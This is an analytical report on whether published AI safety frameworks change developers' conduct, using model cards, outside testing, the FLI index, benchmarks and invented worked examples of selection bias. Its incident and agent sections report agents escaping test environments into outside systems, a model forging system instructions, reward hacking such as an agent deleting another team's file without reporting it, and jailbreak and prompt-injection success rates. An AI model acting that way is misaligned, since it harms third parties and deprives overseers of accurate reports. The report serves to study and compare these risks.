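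No comparable count exists for American developers. SemiAnalysis did not provide one, and The Indian Express says only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published cards or safety reports for some of their major launches. The Chinese figure of 3.6% comes from a strict count of every variant, so it is not comparable with an impression that American companies usually publish cards, which rests on a loose memory of flagship models.

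An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose an adopter makes twelve releases in a year. Four are flagship models with cards at launch, and four are smaller versions of those models with no results of their own. A fifth flagship gets its card three weeks late. The other three releases are different sizes of a cheaper model that has no card, and the company says that it is not a frontier model.

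| What the analyst counts | Result at launch | Result at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Every variant separately | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Each model family once | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Only families the company calls frontier | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The same conduct can score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on the counting rule. SemiAnalysis used the rule in the top row, while a company describing its own record would prefer the one in the bottom row. A fair comparison needs one rule for every developer. The most sensible rule is to count each model family once and date its launch from the first day the public could use the model, whatever the company called the release. The analyst should also use measured ability to decide which models are advanced enough to include, because a developer's own label may depend on whether it has a card ready.

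By 2026 a model card was weaker evidence of what a company would do voluntarily, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The 2025 record is therefore better evidence of what frameworks achieved by themselves.

### Outside testing before release

A developer can also give an independent body access to a model before release. Outside testers have less reason than the company to stop looking when the results are good, so external testing is more demanding than internal testing. It is also harder to measure, because it may be done under confidential agreements and the developer can choose the testers, the depth of their access and often what they publish.

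Non-adopters do it too, as Mistral did with Large 4. In China, companies can submit models for testing to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies registered for tests in June and July, and CAICT was then to issue certificates and publicise results. A company missing from such a round may have refused outside testing or arranged it elsewhere.

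In the United States, the government increasingly decides which models get outside testing. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying the country now has "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". If officials insist on examining the most capable American models, most of which come from adopters, adopters will show more outside testing than non-adopters even if their frameworks have no effect.

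Tests that outsiders run after release avoid part of this problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to an article in the national security law forum Just Security. It did not need the developers' cooperation because anyone can download the weights. But its tests measure how the models behave, and a model that behaves badly could come from a developer that tested it carefully and released it anyway.

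### Delayed and restricted releases

Holding back a model costs a company money, which makes it more persuasive evidence of safety practice than a document. But a delay can only be measured against a planned release date, and companies rarely publish their plans. A company that needed another month to fix a technical fault could claim it was being cautious, and one that delayed for safety might say nothing to avoid alarming investors.

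Delays also have causes unrelated to frameworks. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals. None of those companies had a framework, yet a count of delays would make them look cautious. In the United States, Schneider says the Trump administration took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that officials were still debating how to release Fable 5 and its companion model Mythos 5. Attributing that wait to Anthropic's framework would confuse government policy with the company's own safety practice.

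Restrictions on who can use a model are easier to observe because users notice them, but they too don't clearly separate developers with safety frameworks from those without. Z.ai, which has no published framework, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in early September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Days earlier, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) had reported that Z.ai was about to release an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best Western ones in cybersecurity. Z.ai may have staged the release out of concern about misuse, or because of pressure from regulators or a shortage of computing power.

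The pace of releases is a poor proxy for safety practice. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* describes Chinese developers releasing sixteen models in a month while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. It also reports that DeepSeek and its peers built their following on models that people can download and adapt. Frequent releases are part of that business, and counting them gives a minor variant the same weight as a new flagship.

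A fair comparison would also include only models dangerous enough to justify restricting. Suppose an adopter releases ten models, two of which could help with serious cyberattacks, and it restricts those two. A non-adopter releases ten weaker models and restricts none. The adopter's restriction rate is 20% and the non-adopter's is zero, but the non-adopter had no models dangerous enough to restrict. The comparison should use the share of dangerous models that each company restricted, which requires testing how dangerous the models are.

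### Reported incidents

Incidents seem closest to what the public cares about, since a framework that works should prevent some of them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have all adopted frameworks, each disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision) had entered outside computer systems during tests. Colville reviewed Chinese developers' technical papers and found no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured test environment or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. Outside evaluators had produced no evidence of either.

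Taken at face value, these records suggest that frameworks make companies less safe. But the number of incidents the public hears about is the product of four quantities:

**reported incidents = test runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed**

Frameworks should lower the number of incidents per run if they lead to better containment. But they also commit companies to test more, monitor more closely and report more, which could raise the number of incidents disclosed. A developer that never tests its agents' hacking ability will have no incidents in such tests.

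| | Adopter | Non-adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 1 | 4 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 8 |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 75% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 6 | 1 |

The non-adopter's agents are four times as likely to cause an incident on any given run, yet the adopter reports six times as many incidents. Differences in capability also distort the counts, because an agent that can't escape a test environment will never enter anyone else's systems, however badly its developer runs the tests. Companies with the most capable agents would therefore report more incidents even if every company took the same care, and a single company's count could rise as its agents became more capable, even while its precautions improved.

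The public record gives good reason to think that detection and disclosure are incomplete, even among adopters. Colville notes that Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July 2026 attack against it before OpenAI published its own account. According to The Indian Express, Australia's government announced that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health portals. Semafor cites a former OpenAI board member who suggested that there may be more breaches than are publicly known. Some incidents that count against adopters therefore became public because a victim noticed and was free to speak.

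That route may be less reliable in China, where companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, but American companies and their victims have been more willing to disclose incidents. A lack of publicly reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety in China than in the United States.

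Chinese developers have admitted to milder versions of the same behaviour. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported agents that used their test environments' network access to look for answers elsewhere. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. DeepSeek, which Colville considers the most forthcoming, also disclosed that a model had tried to forge official system instructions. MiniMax has described agents gaming their tasks in some areas but hasn't said whether any tried to leave a test environment. A simple count of reported incidents would make DeepSeek look the most dangerous of these companies and MiniMax among the safest, but the difference may lie in how much each was willing to disclose.

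Companies could also lower their incident counts without making their models safer. Semafor reports that some are considering disconnecting tests from the internet. That would prevent accidents in other people's systems, but critics argue that it would make a model's true abilities harder to measure. A framework could then appear to have reduced incidents while its developer knew less about its models.

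Giving different models the same test removes much of this bias, because the tester controls the number of runs and sees every attempt. Alibaba did this in September 2026, comparing its own Qwen3.8 with models from Z.ai and the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Colville, GLM-5.3 most readily tried to leave the test environment to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 sometimes tried too. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, and it had a commercial interest in how its model compared.

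## The gap in expert grades and in outside tests of models

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index graded nine companies on safety, five with published frameworks and four without, which allows a first estimate of the raw gap between the two groups. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Outside tests of the models depend much less on disclosure, and adopters as a group compare less favorably in them than in the grades.

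### How the index works

The institute chose companies mainly for how capable their models were, according to a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It gathered evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators, ranging from tests of whether a model helps people do harm to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. The evidence came from system cards, research papers, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey that the institute sent out in April.

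Seven reviewers graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The indicators fall into six domains, and reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0, first across reviewers and then across domains.

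| Company | Overall score | Published framework | Signed at Seoul | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Early | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Early | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Early | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Late | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | None | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Late | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None | No | No |
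| Mistral | 0.33 | None | Yes | No |

Reviewers graded the companies against absolute standards, and even Anthropic got only a C+. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development unilaterally.

### The raw gap under each rule

The size of the gap depends on how the analyst sorts the nine companies. The gaps below come from unrounded averages, so some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded figures would give.

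| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework (5 companies) against none (4) | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Early adopters (3) against all others (6) | 2.32 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Early adopters (3) against no framework (4) | 2.32 | 0.64 | 1.68 |
| Seoul signatories (7) against non-signatories (2) | 1.45 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Under the publication rule, adopters lead by 1.15 points, slightly more than a full letter grade. The gap is smallest under the signature rule, which counts Mistral and Z.ai as adopters because they signed the pledge, though neither wrote a framework. Those two average 0.61, slightly less than the 0.67 average for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign.

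The three early adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, account for 88% of the raw gap of 1.15 points. Anthropic scored 2.02 points above the non-adopters' average, OpenAI 1.64, Google DeepMind 1.37, Meta 0.68 and xAI 0.01, and the raw gap is the average of these five leads. Meta and xAI average 0.99, which is 0.35 above the non-adopters, or about the difference between a D and a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework, both outscored xAI.

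This pattern would appear if demanding frameworks changed conduct and thin ones did little, but also if frameworks had no effect and the three most safety-minded companies had written theirs first.

SaferAI's ratings of the frameworks help a little with this question. Among the five adopters, Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-rated frameworks and the highest index scores, and xAI is last on both. But SaferAI rated Meta's framework one point higher than Google DeepMind's, while Google DeepMind's index score is one and a half times Meta's. The strength of the frameworks doesn't explain that difference, but Google DeepMind's longer history of safety research might.

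### Removing the grades for frameworks

One of the six domains grades the frameworks themselves, which automatically favours developers that have one. The institute published only letter grades for each domain, so excluding that domain from the overall grade means converting the letters back into numbers, such as 2.3 for a C+ and 0.7 for a D−.

The conversion loses some information because the institute rounds down. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, since a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI's 0.65 became an F. A converted F therefore means a score below 0.7, not necessarily zero. With all six domains, the converted gap between adopters and non-adopters is 1.22, close to the 1.15 from the exact scores. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the converted gap falls to 1.15.

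Companies also earn credit in the Information Sharing domain for meeting the Seoul commitments and answering the institute's survey. Removing that domain as well leaves a gap of 1.10, so direct credit for having a framework explains very little of the adopters' lead.

The domains differ a great deal from one another.

| Domain | What reviewers graded | Adopters | Non-adopters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
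| Risk Assessment | Testing for dangerous capabilities, inside and outside the company | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | The published framework | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and Accountability | Company structure and whistleblowing | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| Information Sharing | Openness about models, risks and incidents | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
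| Current Harms | Benchmark results, user protections, incidents and military use | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

The gap is widest in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to what frameworks require. Every non-adopter received an F there. Allowing for rounding, the true gap is between 1.08 and 2.16, which is large even at the low end.

However, a reviewer can only grade tests that a company has made public, so the gap of 1.78 describes the testing that outsiders can see. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

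Current Harms grades depend less on companies' own accounts, since four of the nine indicators are benchmarks that outsiders run or curate. On these grades, the adopters' lead shrinks to 0.46. The early adopters still do well, averaging 2.23, but Meta and xAI average 0.35, far below the non-adopters' 1.03. Rounding can't reverse that order. Even if the scores behind Meta's D− and xAI's F averaged almost 0.85, the most those grades allow, they would still be below the non-adopters' average, which can't be lower than 1.03.

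A framework for severe risks might have little influence on the Current Harms domain, which also covers watermarks, privacy and military contracts. The poor results of Meta and xAI are therefore weaker evidence against their frameworks, and much of the early adopters' lead in this domain probably has some other cause.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute relied mainly on public evidence and assumed that official reports were truthful, because it could not verify individual claims. Some important practices left no evidence to grade. For example, nearly every framework commits companies to protecting their model weights, but the institute could not assess how much they spend on this.

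Companies could have filled such gaps by answering the survey, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. The five companies that replied average 1.83 and the four that didn't average 0.58. That gap of 1.25 is larger than the one between companies with and without frameworks. The two groupings differ only in xAI, which has a framework but didn't reply, and Z.ai, which replied but has no framework. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of having a framework from a general willingness to deal with safety researchers.

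It's hard to say how much a company's score in the Future of Life Institute's index drops when it doesn't answer the survey. xAI had answered for every edition until 2026, when it stopped and its score fell from 1.17 in the previous edition to 0.65, but reviewers also found fault with its safety work. Z.ai's and Alibaba's overall scores differ by 0.01, though only Z.ai answered.

Reputation may also affect the grades. Reviewers saw which company they were grading, and people who study AI safety already have opinions about Anthropic and xAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed. If reviewers marked the three early adopters one step too high, such as a B− instead of a C+, and the four non-adopters one step too low, the adopters' average would be 0.18 points too high and the non-adopters' 0.30 too low, since a step is worth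 about 0.3 points. Bias would then account for 0.48 of the 1.15-point gap. Only a much stronger bias could produce the whole gap, but a moderate one could contribute as much to it as the frameworks do.

Asked about its last place, Mistral said that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, so it can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. One indicator in the index is whether a company prevents such removal.

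The objection has some merit for that indicator and similar ones, but much less for dangerous-capability evaluations. An open-weight developer can run these before release as easily as anyone else, and they matter more when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and Alibaba publish open-weight models too and each scored more than twice as high. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

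eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. To learn that, someone has to test the models.

### Stanford's benchmarks in 2025

Stanford University's HELM project runs the same public benchmarks on different developers' models, so the results don't depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute collected results for its index in two tables, *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). AIR-Bench tests models against categories of risk taken from regulations and company policies. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

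| Developer and model | Framework | AIR-Bench | HELM Safety | HarmBench alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 235B | None | 0.79 | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Late | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
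| Z.ai, GLM-4.5-Air | None | 0.55 | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Late | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

On AIR-Bench, the five adopters average 0.74 and the three non-adopters 0.61. But Alibaba scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, and DeepSeek scored higher than xAI. The late adopters average 0.56, again below the non-adopters.

The overall HELM Safety scores understate how much the models differ. Almost all the difference comes from HarmBench, because every model scored at least 0.92 on the other four benchmarks. DeepSeek scored 0.87 overall and Google DeepMind 0.91, but on HarmBench they scored 0.47 and 0.65.

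These results don't independently confirm the expert grades, because both benchmarks are among the indicators for Current Harms. The models also differ in age. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, eight months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers learned a good deal about safety training in between.

### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a much starker difference. When testers used a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best grades in the institute's index, so a test against Grok might have produced a much smaller difference.

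The safeguards of American developers with safety frameworks vary widely in strength. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could break those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All four developers had frameworks, and Google DeepMind's dates from 2024.

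The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a continuing series of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The success rate for chemical weapons is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rates for biological weapons are 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

Single attempts make these rates look more reassuring than they are. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

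**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For twenty attempts at chemical weapons, that gives 25% for the OpenAI model and 69% for the Google one. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and companies can close their accounts, but a gap of about four points on one attempt can grow to more than forty over an afternoon of attempts.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which company made them, so reputation can't affect the results. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing on 11.4%. Both companies have published safety frameworks, but the NVIDIA model failed 38 times as often.

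### When the test treats open models differently

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its own safety index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, including one that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as attacks on computer systems, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction.

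A model that refused every request would top a ranking based on refusals alone, so Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests of the same types. The final score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. With a hypothetical weight of two thirds on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67, and one that handled 90% of both kinds correctly would score 90.

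The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safety filters are in place. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. Testing open-weight models this way is realistic, because someone planning harm would download the weights and leave out the filter. But it complicates the comparison between adopters and non-adopters, since all four non-adopters in the Future of Life Institute's index publish open-weight models.

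Suppose two developers each train a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests. One keeps its weights private and adds a classifier that catches 80% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, so its refusal score is 70 + 0.8 × 30, or 94%. The other publishes its weights and scores 70%, even if it uses an identical classifier on its own website.

Frameworks could explain some of that 24-point difference, because Anthropic built its classifiers to meet a standard in its safety policy. But the open-weight developer would get the same 70% if it adopted Anthropic's policy word for word and still published the weights. The test mixes the effect of a framework with the effect of releasing weights, a decision companies usually make for commercial reasons.

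That distinction may not matter to users and regulators, because the risk is real whatever caused it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in one evaluation GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. The distinction does matter to a government deciding whether to require frameworks, because a framework that leaves the weights public might reduce the risk very little.

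Dedicated independent studies of open-weight models also barely exist, according to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which compares those three models with Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, commissioned the study itself.

### Agents that cheat

The most recent tests concern agents, which can do damage without any malicious user. One problem is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of its success without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for it, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

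Another problem is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own test of cheating, CheatBench, and its results appear in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The prompt-injection rates and most of the reward-hacking rates come from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

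| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Cheating (CheatBench) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 11%; Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Google's Gemini 75%; DeepSeek 75%; xAI's Grok 78% |
| Prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

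DeepSeek and Moonshot are the only companies in the table without frameworks. On CheatBench, the four adopters did better on average than DeepSeek (51% against 75%), which is the expected direction, but their lead comes entirely from Anthropic and Meta. Google matched DeepSeek, and xAI did worse. On prompt injection, an adopter had the worst result.

A company's name can be a poor predictor of how its models behave. Google's models resisted planted instructions better than almost any others, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reward-hacking rate Fakti reported. Gray Swan found much lower rates for Google's newer models, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released under the same framework. An analyst who picked Gemini 3.8 Flash to represent Google would get a very different answer from one who picked Neon, so analysts need to set the rule for choosing models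 before they see the results.

The two tests of cheating also give different results for OpenAI. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places in Gray Swan's ranking. On CheatBench, Meta's model came second with 39%, so any OpenAI model tested there must have cheated at least that often. The tests use different tasks and may define cheating differently, and a difference of a few points between companies on either one means little.

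According to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker. That fits the prompt injection results for Moonshot and NVIDIA, but the models with the highest reward-hacking rates are closed models from Google and xAI.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the results of such tests. Fakti reports that it worked with Gray Swan on twelve of the tracker's seventeen benchmarks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) says that it developed the list of risks behind Artificial Analysis' index with Microsoft. The poor results of NVIDIA's own model suggest that the company didn't bias Gray Swan's tests in its favour. Another worry is that NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, helped to decide which harms count, and companies tend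 to measure the harms they already know how to prevent.

### Non-adopters that score well

Some measurements show almost no difference between adopters and non-adopters. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, last updated in early 2026, gives preliminary safety scores for 17 models, which the researchers say they will revise after peer review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score, 81 out of 100. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have 73, and Grok 4.20 has 71. The narrow range may also mean that the tests are too easy to separate models, a problem that four of the five HELM Safety benchmarks had in 2025.

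*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post on LessWrong, followed families of models over a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models posed a consistently low risk. In models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, the risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons spiked early and then declined. In xAI's Grok models, the risk of loss of control rose sharply.

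DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax therefore reduced these risks without publishing frameworks. They may have responded to Chinese regulators or customers, or copied safeguards that adopters developed. If they copied safeguards, the raw gap understates the effect of frameworks.

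## Why safety-minded companies adopt frameworks, and what that does to the comparison

Alibaba and DeepSeek reduced some of their models' risks without publishing frameworks, so other things can also make a developer more careful. These include the beliefs of a company's founders, the people it hires and the rules that govern its board. They also influence whether the company writes a framework, which creates the selection problem.

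### How safety culture leads to both testing and a framework

If a company's founders believe that AI could help someone start a pandemic, they will probably hire biologists to test their models for that danger and agree to publish a document promising such tests. The company will then have both the tests and the document, even if the document changed nothing. Safety culture, meaning how seriously the people in a company take severe risks, is a confounder because it affects both whether the company adopts a framework and what safety practices it follows.

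Hiring strengthens the link between a company's concern for safety and its adoption of a framework. Researchers who worry about severe risks tend to apply to companies that share the worry, and once inside they press for tests and written commitments. Keeping a promise to test every major model also costs less for a company that already employs people to do it than for one that would have to build a team.

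Some companies also have unusual legal structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated purpose besides profit. According to the Future of Life Institute, a trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic can select a growing share of its board and eventually a majority. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a foundation still controls its commercial arm. In principle, such boards can accept delays that ordinary shareholders would resist, which makes it easier for the companies to promise delays in writing.

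Legal structure is only a rough guide to a company's culture. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary profit-making company and still published a framework five months after OpenAI did. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, the same month it signed the Seoul commitments.

Published research may be a better guide. The institute counts papers from each company on reducing extreme risks. In 2023 Google DeepMind published 13, Anthropic seven and OpenAI two, while the other six companies in the index published none. Google DeepMind published all 13 before its framework. The zeros for xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are weak evidence, because all three were founded that year and had little time to publish. Meta and Alibaba were already established and did have time.

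### What the early adopters did before their frameworks

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Before the release, according to the model's system card, the company had more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, look for ways the model could do harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers, and found them ineffective at it. The same team, which later became METR, also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI published its trial safety framework nine months after GPT-4's release.

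Google DeepMind's record is similar. In May 2023 its researchers published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and for any inclination to use them, and basing decisions about training, release and security on the results. Much of what Google DeepMind promised in its framework a year later was already in that paper.

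The early adopters made voluntary safety commitments to the White House before any company had published a framework. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies pledged to have their own staff and outside experts test their models for biological and chemical risks, hacking ability and the capacity to self-replicate.

This history shows that the early adopters would have done some testing without frameworks, so A₀, their average score in the world without frameworks, is well above zero. It is much weaker evidence of how much testing they would have done. One round of tests on a flagship model doesn't show that a company tests routinely, whereas a framework calls for tests on every model that meets its conditions, including those that attract little outside interest. The Alignment Research Center's tests were also limited, because it worked with early versions of GPT-4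 that it could not train further for the tasks.

Signing the White House pledge doesn't explain which companies went on to write a framework. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection made the same promises on the same day as the early adopters. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not publish frameworks until 2025, and Inflection was not on METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frameworks.

### Whether frameworks only wrote down existing practice

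If the early adopters were already testing their models, their frameworks may only have recorded existing practice. A company that tests 80% of its releases could publish a promise to test 80% and carry on as before. An auditor would find full compliance, but the framework would have had no effect. Evidence that companies keep their promises therefore doesn't show that the promises changed what they do.

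A framework that only records what a company already does can still have an effect later. Suppose competition intensifies and, without a written promise, the company would let its testing slip from 80% to 60%. If the framework keeps testing at 80%, its effect is 20 points, but comparing the company's record before and after adoption would show no change.

One account from inside Anthropic suggests that its framework put pressure on the company, which it would not have done if it only described what Anthropic was going to do anyway. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed a threshold could force a slowdown while competitors kept building.

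Karnofsky also said he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is second-hand, from an article that argues against leaving companies to write their own rules, but it is more credible because it is awkward for someone close to the policy to admit. It is evidence that the framework put pressure on the company. It is less clear that this made the company safer, since the pressure fell on how staff interpreted test results.

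In February 2026, once the commitment had become expensive, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause development if it could not meet its own standards. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate lost returns. A framework can therefore protect a practice from competition only until the company changes the text.

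### A worked example with ten companies

An invented example shows how much selection can inflate the raw gap between companies with and without frameworks. Of ten companies, five are safety-minded. Four of those five publish a framework, and so does one of the other five. Safety-minded companies test 80% of their releases without a framework and 90% with one, while the others test 20% without and 30% with. On average, the companies with frameworks test 78% of their releases and those without test 32%, a gap of 46 points, although a framework adds only 10.

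| Companies | Number | Tested without a framework | Tested in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded adopters | 4 | 80% | 90% |
| Other adopters | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Safety-minded non-adopters | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Other non-adopters | 4 | 20% | 20% |

The adopters' average is (4 × 90 + 30) ÷ 5, or 78%. The non-adopters' is (80 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5, or 32%. The raw gap is 46 points. Without frameworks the adopters would have averaged (4 × 80 + 20) ÷ 5, or 68%, so the gap divides as follows:

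**46 (raw gap) = 10 (effect of frameworks) + 36 (selection)**

Treating the raw gap as the effect of frameworks would overstate that effect more than fourfold. Even if frameworks had no effect, the gap would still be 36 points.

The selection term is the difference in how the two kinds of company behave without a framework, multiplied by the difference between safety-minded companies' share of adopters and their share of non-adopters. Here the difference in behaviour is 60 points. Safety-minded companies make up four fifths of adopters and one fifth of non-adopters, a difference of three fifths, so the selection term is 36 points. Changing only which companies adopt gives very different gaps between adopters and non-adopters.

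| Safety-minded companies that adopt | Other companies that adopt | Adopters' average | Non-adopters' average | Raw gap | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 66% | 44% | 22 | 12 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 78% | 32% | 46 | 36 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% | 20% | 70 | 60 |

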